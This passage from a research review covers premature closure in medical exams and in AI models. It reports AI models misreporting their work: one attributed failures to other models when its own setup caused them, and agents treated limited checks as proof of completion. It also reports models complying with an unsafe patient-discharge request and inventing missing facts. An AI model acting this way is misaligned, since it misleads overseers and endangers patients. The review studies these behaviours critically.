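| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Under certainty-based marking, students do best on average by choosing the certainty level that matches their real chance of being right. They should still answer every question, because a guess at level 1 can't lose marks. The scheme therefore rewards something close to a working diagnosis, an answer that the student admits may be wrong, rather than abstention.

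Students seem able to use the scale. In 107 voluntary practice sessions on true-false physiology questions, their answers were correct 56% of the time at level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, each within the range for which that level is best. In four sessions, students were clearly overconfident at level 3.

*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) examined 17 medical exams that counted towards students' results, each with more than 300 students. Reliability was 0.92 with certainty-based marks and 0.89 with a simple count of correct answers. Gardner-Medwin also split each exam into odd- and even-numbered questions. Certainty-based marks on one half predicted the number of correct answers on the other half slightly better (a correlation of 0.829) than the number of correct answers did (0.814). This is evidence against the objection about risk-taking,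 because marks that mainly reflected boldness should have predicted plain knowledge less well. However, the students had practised the method, and he had raised the marks of those who misjudged their certainty. Large adjustments for underconfidence were about six times as common as large ones for overconfidence.

Attitudes to risk affect the certainty levels students choose. In *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021) studied 334 first-year physiotherapy students in six exams and found that they tended to understate their certainty when they were likely to be right and overstate it when they were likely to be wrong. A student who reports high certainty in a poor answer may therefore be gambling rather than overconfident.

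Certainty-based marking has shown little sign of improving what students learn. In *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019) found that using it in practice tests made students like the course more but did not raise their final exam scores. In *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022) reported that 78% of students in a voluntary revision exam thought the method fair and 94% thought it useful, though they wanted more practice before it counted towards their grades.

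### Scoring against the spread of expert opinion

Questions on the script concordance test have no single correct answer. Each one gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new finding, and the student rates how the finding affects the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (almost ruled out) to +2 (almost certain). In one example, a 63-year-old woman has weakness on her left side, and the possible diagnosis is a brain abscess. The student learns that she had dental work a month ago and rates whether this makes an abscess more likely, less likely or neither.

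*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a scoring method in which a panel of 10 to 20 experienced doctors takes the test first. A student's credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular one. If 15 doctors chose −2, two chose −1 and one chose 0, those answers earn 1, 0.13 and 0.07 marks, and any other answer earns nothing. A student can therefore get partial credit for a judgement that some experts share. An answer of 0 means that the finding makes no difference, not that the student doesn't know.

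Scores on script concordance tests rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70% and a group of students averaged 65%. In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2020), 209 students explained their answers in writing, and nearly all the answers that earned credit came with reasoning that matched the experts'.

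The scoring of script concordance tests may favour people who avoid strong opinions. *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2013) showed that extreme answers earn less credit on average than those near the middle. In a reanalysis of one test, it found that someone who answered 0, the midpoint of the scale, to every question would have outscored most of the people who took it.

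That test had a panel of only eight. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, repeated the calculation for three tests with panels of at least 15. Answering 0 throughout would have scored 52% to 53%, compared with averages of 59% to 68% for participants and 36% to 43% for random guesses. This strategy no longer beat most people, but it would have passed two of the three tests if the pass mark were two standard deviations below average. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used it. They suggest including fewer questions for which most experts answer 0, though this would make it harder to test whether students can recognise irrelevant information.

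In *The script concordance test*, Custers (2018) thinks students would soon learn to avoid 0 instead. He objects more strongly to treating the majority's opinion as the truth, especially since the experts don't have to explain their answers. He would use the test for teaching but not for deciding who passes. He also argues that asking about one diagnosis at a time encourages students to ignore the alternatives, like a doctor who takes relief from steroids as proof of vasculitis.

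*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025) also gave the test to four language models. They answered 750 questions and did much worse than they usually do on medical multiple-choice exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, at 63.6%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but not senior residents or experienced doctors. A later version of the study included ten models. PcMED Project's summary of it, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, reports that the models trained for step-by-step reasoning gave too many extreme answers.

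This looks like overconfidence, but the scoring method that Lineberry and colleagues criticised would mark down anyone who favours extreme answers, so the scores may exaggerate the problem. Reasoning training didn't have a consistent effect on scores. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored highest, at 67.8%, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, scored below GPT-4o. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may answer differently.

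### Do exams change how doctors handle uncertainty?

Harendza (2024) argues in the editorial *Dealing with uncertainty* that widespread multiple-choice testing suggests to students that there is always a correct answer. She adds that students who must constantly prove their knowledge often suppress uncertainty. Such students may become doctors who find it hard to say "I don't know yet", but this is conjecture.

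The exam studies show only that students respond to the scoring rules of the exam they are taking. The residents in Ravesloot's study left more than a quarter of the questions unanswered when the rules made that worthwhile, so they could evidently still hold back an answer, even though most had presumably taken many exams that rewarded guessing.

A link between exam results and tolerance of uncertainty wouldn't show that exams shape that tolerance, because tolerance can also affect exam results. *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades* (2024) reports that Portuguese medical students with either very high or very low aversion to ambiguity left more blanks and got fewer answers right in an immunology exam that penalized wrong answers. This pattern did not appear in a microbiology exam.

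Exams also give students no practice in deciding what to find out next, even when they reward leaving a question blank. A student who chooses "don't know" moves on to the next question, whereas a doctor who doesn't know can examine the patient again or order a test.

Following Dutch students trained before and after the 2022 change into their work as doctors would not settle the conjecture, because the schools all switched together and any difference could be due to something else that changed over the same years. Researchers could instead randomly assign students to a few years of practice with plain or certainty-based marking, then give both groups simulated patients and record how much they find out before settling on a diagnosis and how often they are right.

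## Do AI models commit to an answer too early?

In medical tests published in 2026, most AI models often gave a definite answer when the information did not support one, and they rarely asked for more unless their instructions encouraged it. It is less clear whether they drop good alternatives too early, as doctors do in premature closure. Some tests counted any direct answer as a failure, and some of the most striking figures partly reflect how the researchers graded the answers. The tests did not include the newest models.

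### Exam questions with the right answer removed

In a May 2026 study, Handler and colleagues tested five models: DeepSeek R1, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They took 500 questions based on US medical licensing exams and 490 from African medical schools, and deleted the correct option from half the questions in each set. They mixed the faulty questions with the sound ones and did not tell the models that any were faulty. The instructions allowed a model to abstain if no option was appropriate, so the right response to a faulty question was to abstain.

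The models chose one of the remaining options for 53% to 82% of the faulty questions, depending on the model and the exam. The average was about 70% on both exams.

A second prompt required models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. It included the sentence "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The average fell to 48%. Grok 3 changed most, from 75% to 29% on the US exam, but it also got fewer of the sound questions right. The other four models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on the sound questions, while the share of faulty questions they answered fell by about 18 points.

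Whether that trade is worth making depends on how many questions have no right answer. If u is the share of faulty questions, and preventing a wrong answer is worth as much as keeping a correct one, the prompt breaks even for these four models when

18u = 1 × (1 − u), which gives u ≈ 5%

The prompt was clearly worthwhile in this test because half the questions were faulty. Judging by the figures, the four models could also apparently tell faulty questions from sound ones to some extent. Otherwise, the prompt should have made them hold back about equally on both.

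This test can't show whether the models stopped looking too soon, because they already had the whole case. These exams ask for the best answer, and when that is removed, another option may still be reasonable. Suppose a question asks which antibiotic to give for pneumonia, and the researchers delete the first-choice drug. A model that picks a remaining drug that some hospitals would use has ranked the options sensibly but ignored the instruction to abstain. The main measure also counts hesitant and confident choices the same. No doctors took the altered exams, so there is no human rate for comparison.

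### Vague questions and urgent ones

Handler and colleagues also tested the models on 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The models answered 30% of these inappropriately on average. Physicians wrote a further 191 requests to draw out unsafe answers, and the models failed 78% of those. The table shows the failure rate with the ordinary instructions, then with the cautionary prompt.

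| Model | HealthBench questions | Adversarial requests | African exam, faulty questions | US exam, faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 | 68 → 47 | 64 → 42 |
| Grok 3 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 | 73 → 34 | 75 → 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 | 82 → 66 | 81 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 | 53 → 45 | 55 → 48 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 | 74 → 48 | 78 → 53 |

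The 30% average depends heavily on the mix of questions. In 250 of the 861 questions, the user gave enough information to be answered directly, so a direct answer could not count as a failure. Without those questions, the average would be about 42%.

The models did worst on 181 vague questions that showed no sign of danger. Physicians had judged that these questions needed more context, but the models answered without asking for it 73% to 96% of the time. They failed 5% to 36% of the time on 180 questions that were equally vague but possibly urgent. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of danger but tend to overlook missing information when a situation seems harmless.

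That may be true, but the two groups of questions had different marking rules. A reply to a low-risk question failed if it answered directly without asking for clarification. A reply to an urgent question failed if it gave advice without sending the patient for appropriate care. A model could therefore pass an urgent question by telling the patient to go to hospital, without asking anything. If the low-risk rule had applied to both groups, the gap might have been much smaller.

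The low-risk rule can also penalise a reply that keeps several possibilities open. One patient described recurrent hand tremors with few other details. With the ordinary instructions, Grok 3 gave a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. With the cautionary prompt, it mentioned possible causes only briefly and focused on seeing a healthcare provider and when to seek emergency care. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75. The second reply may well be better advice, but the first had not settled on a diagnosis either. A question about the patient's medicines would have been more useful than a long list, since some drugs cause tremor. However, the ordinary instructions asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage a model to ask a question.

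The adversarial requests are even less like premature closure in the medical sense, because a model can fail one despite having the right diagnosis. When a user asked for discharge notes for the child with signs of appendicitis, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the discharge under both sets of instructions, sometimes while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 pointed out the risk but went along with the discharge anyway, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

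### Models grading models

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each graded all the open-ended replies in the main analysis, and no human did. Handler and colleagues report GPT-5.4's grades as their main results. Both models were also among those being graded, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate on the HealthBench questions by its own grades.

The two judges' agreement on premature closure had a kappa of 0.685, far higher than the near-zero values among the physicians who looked for biases in written cases. If each judge called about 30% of replies premature, they disagreed on about one reply in eight. That much disagreement could easily change the order of GPT-5.4, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose rates were within five points of one another, but it is unlikely to explain why DeepSeek R1 failed twice as often as GPT-5.4. The exam results don't have this problem, because a program can check whether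 a model chose an option.

The models' rankings also changed from test to test. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most likely to answer a faulty exam question and the least likely to fail an adversarial request. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on the faulty questions and the second worst on HealthBench. If a single tendency to commit too early caused all these failures, the rankings should have been more consistent. The tests probably measure several habits, including picking from whatever options are listed, answering without asking questions, and following bad instructions.

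### Psychiatric notes with too little information

The psychiatric test in *Ask Before You Diagnose* uses real notes, which sometimes lack the information for a diagnosis, so it doesn't need faulty questions. Psychiatrists read 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian hospital and decided whether each one supported a diagnosis. Notes had up to five sections, and if a note supported a diagnosis, the psychiatrists marked the first section at which one became possible.

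When models were given a complete note and explicitly told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, most still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases that the psychiatrists considered insufficient. In another version, the notes arrived one section at a time, and models could get the next section by asking for more information. They often gave a diagnosis before the psychiatrists' threshold, which ended the case, and rarely asked for more unless the instructions mentioned that option. The researchers point out that in *AbstentionBench*, too, models abstained least reliably on a set of medical questions.

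The psychiatrists also found it hard to judge when a note contained too little information for a diagnosis. Two of them read every note. They agreed that the information was insufficient in 9% of cases and disagreed in about 10%, which a senior colleague settled. So for about half of the notes that at least one psychiatrist found insufficient, the other thought a diagnosis was possible. This disagreement can't fully explain the models' errors. At most 53% of the cases finally labeled "insufficient" were disputed, so a model that diagnosed more than 60% of them must have diagnosed some that both psychiatrists considered insufficient.

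As one would expect, diagnoses made before the threshold were less accurate than those made on time. This doesn't show how much waiting would have helped, because cases that need more sections give a model more chances to answer early and may also be harder.

Cautionary instructions had a greater downside here than in the exams. They reduced premature diagnoses, but the models then abstained too often in cases where the psychiatrists thought the information was sufficient. Perhaps it is easier to notice that every option in a list is wrong than to judge whether an incomplete psychiatric history is enough for a diagnosis.

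### Blood-cancer cases in three rounds

Models in the tests above mostly received information without choosing which medical tests to order. Braitsch and colleagues made them choose in OncoRounds, a blood-cancer test published in July 2026. A haematologist wrote its 20 complex cases, partly so that models could not have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds: a first visit, the first week in hospital, and the detailed laboratory work that guides long-term treatment. In each round, a model requests information until it commits to a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

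Of the 32 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 68%, and the average was 56%. The models averaged 67% on the diagnosis, 59% on treatment and 44% on the differential diagnosis, which was every model's weakest part.

They also requested much less information in the last round.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Share of available data obtained | 57% | 26% |
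| Diagnosis fully correct | 48.7% | 41.6% |
| Diagnosis partly correct | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Diagnosis wrong | 17.0% | 11.6% |

The share of data obtained was still 57% in the second round, so the drop came at the end. Some models made only one or two requests in the last round before answering, so they did not get genetic results that determine which treatment a patient should have. By the value-of-information standard, they stopped too soon.

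Models that obtained more of the available data scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). This doesn't prove that asking for more would improve a given model's score, since a better model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a model the results it never requested and seeing whether its diagnosis improved. No doctors took the test, so it is also unclear how much data a haematologist would have requested.

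A model can use little data even when it keeps looking for more. Only 59% of requests produced any information. About 15% asked for a result that was not available until a later round, which suggests that some models were looking for the right kind of evidence too early. Braitsch and colleagues also suggest that conversation length may have contributed. By the last round, the conversation could exceed 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and models use information from the middle of a long text less reliably. A model that has lost track of earlier results may behave much like one that has settled on a diagnosis. *CLIMB* (2026), a test of diagnosis in patients with several conditions at once, states more generally that research on doctors' errors provides useful concepts "without identifying the mechanism of an LLM failure".

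### Did the models stick to their first diagnosis?

Braitsch and colleagues report strong anchoring. Of the 630 runs with a full set of diagnoses, 323 had a first-round diagnosis that was not fully correct, and in 212 of those (65.6%) the last-round diagnosis was not fully correct either.

This figure is weaker evidence of anchoring than it seems. Across all 630 runs, 58.4% of the final diagnoses were not fully correct. If the first diagnosis had no influence on the last, about 58% of the 323 runs would still have ended without a fully correct diagnosis. The observed rate is only about seven percentage points higher. Anchoring might not explain even that difference, because a weak model with a hard case is likely to be wrong in both rounds even if its first answer doesn't influence its second.

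Braitsch and colleagues also say that incorrect diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones. By their counts, the difference was smaller, with 66% of incorrect diagnoses persisting compared with 49% of correct ones.

Later rounds also required more specific diagnoses. At first a model could earn full marks for naming the right syndrome, but by the end it also needed the genetic subtype and the risk category. In one case, 29 runs began with a correct diagnosis, and 26 of those had "deteriorated" by the last round. The models had correctly identified a bone marrow disorder called myelodysplastic syndrome, then correctly changed the diagnosis to acute myeloid leukaemia as new results came in. They lost marks for not giving the full classification of the leukaemia, even though changing a diagnosis to fit new evidence is the opposite of premature closure. Over the whole test,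 the share of diagnoses that were plainly wrong fell by about a third.

The weak scores for differential diagnosis also need to be interpreted with care. They measure how well a model's alternatives matched a list written by experts, and Braitsch and colleagues accept that this is the most subjective part of the test. Seventeen of the models also produced a full record of their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models taking the test, graded these records, and the researchers checked a sample of 50. These models earned 89% of the available marks for the range and ordering of possible diagnoses, so they did list alternatives, though often not the ones the experts had listed. They earned 78% for weighing rival explanations and contrary evidence.

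The same grader marked reasoning errors in 89 of 1,008 records (8.8%). Search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring were the most common, which is why Braitsch and colleagues call them the dominant ways models failed. But premature closure was marked in at most 8.8% of records, while more than half of the diagnoses were not fully correct.

The 8.8% may be too low, because the researchers counted incomplete investigation and missed findings separately. A record can also look sound when a model has asked for too little information, since the model can't discuss a result it never received.

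Language models differed in how often they corrected a first diagnosis that was not fully correct. Claude Opus 4.5 had corrected all six of its diagnoses by the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven out of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B, a smaller model, corrected one out of 14.

### Research projects with no answer key

Research outside medicine is another test, because a researcher has to decide when to stop working on a question. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives models tasks from its own employees' work and grades the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong reported that none of six models met the standard the group expects of its staff. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts.

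*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how this led GPT-6 Astra to a false conclusion in the previous month's tests. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own set-up had caused them. This is close to premature closure as doctors define it, because there was a reasonable alternative explanation and Astra could have checked it by raising the limit and trying again.

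Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested longer projects by giving AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work unsupervised, the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the results and firmly rejected both.

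Both agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, began with ideas similar to the human researchers' but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Both finished hours before the deadline with more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent, although their instructions had encouraged them to use all of it. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

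The agents kept going in the same direction even though they had not judged their papers to be good. Their instructions required them to get reviews from other AI systems, and in dozens of rounds of revision these reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than going back. A doctor who closes prematurely, by contrast, usually feels sure of the diagnosis. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the project, reports that the research team disagreed about why the agents didn't change course. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, and others thought they had become locked into an early view and couldn't make use of criticism.

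Two projects are too few to say how common this is, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes the same pattern in the records of 64 attempts by nine agents to solve open scientific problems. Agents often treated a limited check as proof that the whole task was complete. When they noticed that they had missed a requirement, they tended to write down the shortfall instead of fixing it.

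*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a much larger survey, in which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' papers. Models trained to reason step by step explored a wider range of hypotheses than other models, whose ideas were much alike. However, no model proposed a null hypothesis, the possibility that there is no effect, unless asked to.

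### Newer models and better exploration

The three clinical studies used models available by spring 2026, some of which were already old. In OncoRounds, newer models tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.51 with release date), so the failure rates above may be higher than those of current models.

Newer models seem to explore better, at least in some settings. ARC-AGI-3, a test created by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures whether a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out how to solve it. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt says that Astra explored better than earlier models and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The result depended on the software around the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

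These environments respond to every action, so a wrong idea soon fails. Patients give much less reliable feedback. The man with the brain tumour, for example, felt well for a month on treatment for the wrong disease.

AI agents have also corrected themselves without a person telling them to. In an experiment described in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), hundreds of agents spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. They often did so within hours of announcing a result, so they had committed too early but did not hold on to the mistake. The agents could check a claim by running code, whereas a model reading a patient's notes has to ask someone to examine the patient or order a test.

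## Does training on checkable questions make models answer when they should not?

Yes, it does in open models, which researchers can download and train themselves. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on questions that all had answers, these models declined unanswerable questions less often. The cause seems to be the choice of questions and the scoring, not reinforcement learning itself, because the same method made models decline more often when declining was rewarded on some questions. But models also guessed a great deal before this training. Nobody outside the companies can run the same comparison on the leading commercial models.

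### How the reward discourages declining

A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each one's reward, 1 or 0, with the average for the group:

A_i = (r_i − m) / σ

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

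Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two match the answer key, five are wrong, and one says that the information is insufficient. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each of the other six. Training therefore makes the reply that declined to answer less likely, just as it does the wrong answers.

If all eight replies to a question fail, every reward equals the average and the question has no effect on the model. So only questions the model can sometimes answer make it less likely to decline, and on those, trying was the better choice. The harm comes if the model also becomes less likely to decline questions that have no answer. When every training question is complete and has an answer key, nothing in the training counteracts this, because declining is never the right response.

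Such habits can spread because training on every question adjusts the same network. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two models to judge whether short computer programs were correct. A model earned a fixed reward for the verdict "correct", whether or not it was true, and a different reward for giving an input that made a faulty program fail. When the reward for exposing faults was very high, the models also began to find fault with sound programs, and called only about half of them correct.

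Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a small model on school mathematics with a fixed reward for "I don't know". When that reward was large enough relative to the reward for a right answer, the model stopped answering at least 80% of the problems, though they all had answers. This never happened when attempting an answer earned more reward on average. Ordinary RLVR gives no reward for "I don't know", so, as in single-answer exams, attempting an answer always earns at least as much.

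### The same models before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, using an older algorithm than GRPO but the same kind of reward. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply was never rewarded.

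All four models declined unanswerable questions less often after the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. It was therefore already guessing on 70% of them before the training, about three-quarters of its final rate of 92%.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training, except that they replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows how often each model declined the unanswerable word problems after each kind of training.

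| Model | Trained only on answerable problems | Trained with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% |

The models in both columns were trained by the same method, so the difference must come from the questions and what was rewarded. This is good evidence that answer-forcing is a cause, at least in the three larger models, since the smallest hardly changed.

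The scoring may exaggerate the loss. Shi and colleagues counted a reply as declining only if it gave "I don't know" as the final answer in the required format. If a model explained why a problem was impossible but then put something else in the answer box, they counted the reply as a guess. All four models were small by current standards, with at most eight billion parameters.

### Evidence from AbstentionBench

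*AbstentionBench* covers far more kinds of question. Researchers at Meta assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in 20 sets, including questions with false premises, unknown answers or missing details. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. For three of the sets, the researchers took standard mathematics and science questions and deleted the context needed to answer them.

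Two reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models from which developers had made them. They did worse at this even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most with answerable questions.

Neither reasoning model had gone through RLVR at that step, although this result is often taken as evidence about RLVR. Their developers had trained them to imitate worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a larger model that had been trained with RLVR. The two models may have copied R1's tendency to answer rather than decline, or they may have learned it just from training on thousands of solutions that all end in an answer.

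A comparison of the Tulu 3 models is more informative, because their developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate good replies. The second trained it on preferences between pairs of replies, and the third used RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. For most kinds of unanswerable question, the first two stages made the model decline more often, and the RLVR stage made it decline less often. The researchers found the same pattern in a larger version.

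Questions with missing context, which most resemble an incomplete medical history, were the exception. The rate of declining to answer them fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before RLVR began. The researchers suggest that the replies used for imitation included few cases of this kind. If so, the cause was still a lack of training examples in which declining was right, but the reward for matching an answer key did not contribute.

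Giving a model longer to reason didn't help either. The researchers stopped one of the reasoning models at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more reasoning, it got more of the answerable questions right, but it didn't decline unanswerable ones more often, and on one set of questions it declined them less often.

Another language model classified replies as declining or not, and it agreed with human judges 88% of the time. Errors at that rate could hide or create small differences between stages, but they are unlikely to explain a consistent fall across 20 sets of questions.

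### Newer reasoning models

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, but later research has found similar behaviour. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. The models were warned that information might be missing. The reasoning versions were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the ordinary versions tended to show the opposite pattern.

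Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the gap. But the gap can widen just because the model gets better at answerable questions, which is what reasoning training is meant to achieve. If a model correctly answers 60% of answerable questions and correctly declines 60% of the others, and training raises the first figure to 80% without changing the second, a 20-point gap appears even though the model guesses no more than before. The ordinary and reasoning versions also usually differ by several stages of training, and RLVR may be only one of them.

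The study also tested 83 people on 24 of the questions, and all the reasoning models were worse than people at recognising unanswerable ones. However, the people had an easier task because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before writing anything. The models had to decline without being offered that choice.

### Noticing that information is missing

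A model can answer an incomplete question because it fails to detect that information is missing, or it can detect this and answer anyway. Researchers can look for the difference in reasoning models, whose written reasoning often mentions missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models usually identified what was missing within the first quarter of their reasoning. *AbstentionBench* found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers.

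Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied how five open reasoning models handle mathematics problems that lack necessary information. They told the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models still declined only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in one set. In some failures, the model invented a missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge in a problem about shopping by television. In others, it repeatedly noted that information was missing but ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.

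Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases in which a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it could correctly reply "I don't know". When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason.

Neither result proves that the model had recognised beforehand that the question was unanswerable. "I don't know" is also a sensible reply from a model interrupted halfway through a problem it could have solved. Asking why a question is unanswerable tells the model that it is, and the model may have found the reason only then.

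Liu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the network's internal activity. For most of the models, it was right more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning. These networks therefore held information that could have separated the two kinds of question, though the classifier doesn't show whether the models used it. Bottman and Oblomkov found something similar in a logic task. After a model had learned in training to claim that false conclusions followed from a set of rules, a classifier fitted before that training could still recover the correct answer from the model's internal activity.

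The clearest figures come from Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. They used a language model to judge whether each piece of reasoning recognised that information was missing, and checked its judgements against human ones. They didn't interrupt the reasoning, so they avoided giving the model being tested a hint.

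Gu and colleagues trained two open models with GRPO on questions that included incomplete ones. The share of incomplete questions that the models declined to answer rose from 21.1% to 63.6% for one model and from 18.6% to 52.7% for the other. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can increase declining as well as reduce it. But the models identified the missing information in 77.8% and 64.7% of incomplete questions, so each still answered at least 18% of the questions it had identified as incomplete.

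A person who reads only the final answer will usually see no sign of this. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Some of the questions left out what they were referring to, and only 27 of the 471 answers to these questions first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

The doctors in the glioblastoma case had come to treat their diagnosis as certain, whereas the models' reasoning still contained the objection and only the final answer left it out. The models were more like a student who knows a question is flawed but ticks a box because a blank scores no marks.

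### What happens to confidence

RLVR can also raise a model's confidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on a 2024 competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

Overconfidence rose by less, from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of it was present before training. Ma and colleagues measured it with a version of the expected calibration error that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. They estimated confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the words it produces. A model can assign high probabilities to its words without estimating whether the answer is right.

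Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked for such an estimate directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on questions about a set of paragraphs, then tested it on similar questions and on six unrelated question sets.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
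| Unrelated questions | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Calibration improved on similar questions and got worse on unrelated ones, but the model's confidence apparently rose to near-certainty on both. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which is about 93% before training and 100% afterwards for both kinds of question. Calibration apparently improved on the similar questions only because the model got more of them right. Its confidence had barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training and no longer did so at all afterwards.

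Each training question in this experiment needed two paragraphs to answer, but Damani and colleagues removed one of them from a third of the questions and both from another third. They left the answer key unchanged, so the model could earn the reward by guessing correctly but not by declining to answer. Training on incomplete questions did not make the model cautious, because the scoring still favoured guessing.

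### Does the training narrow the range of answers?

If RLVR taught models to consider fewer possibilities, it would be a closer match for premature closure in doctors. Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that it does. For a given question, the training maximises the total probability of all the responses that earn the reward:

J = Σ π(y), summed over every correct response y

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes response y. They say that, unless the training includes a term that encourages variety, any best solution puts all the probability on a single correct response.

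The formula allows a model to narrow to one response but does not require it to. A model that always writes the same correct response has J = 1, but so does a model that writes two different correct responses, each half the time. In practice, the model may still drift towards one response, because a correct answer that is already common appears more often in the samples, so training reinforces it more often.

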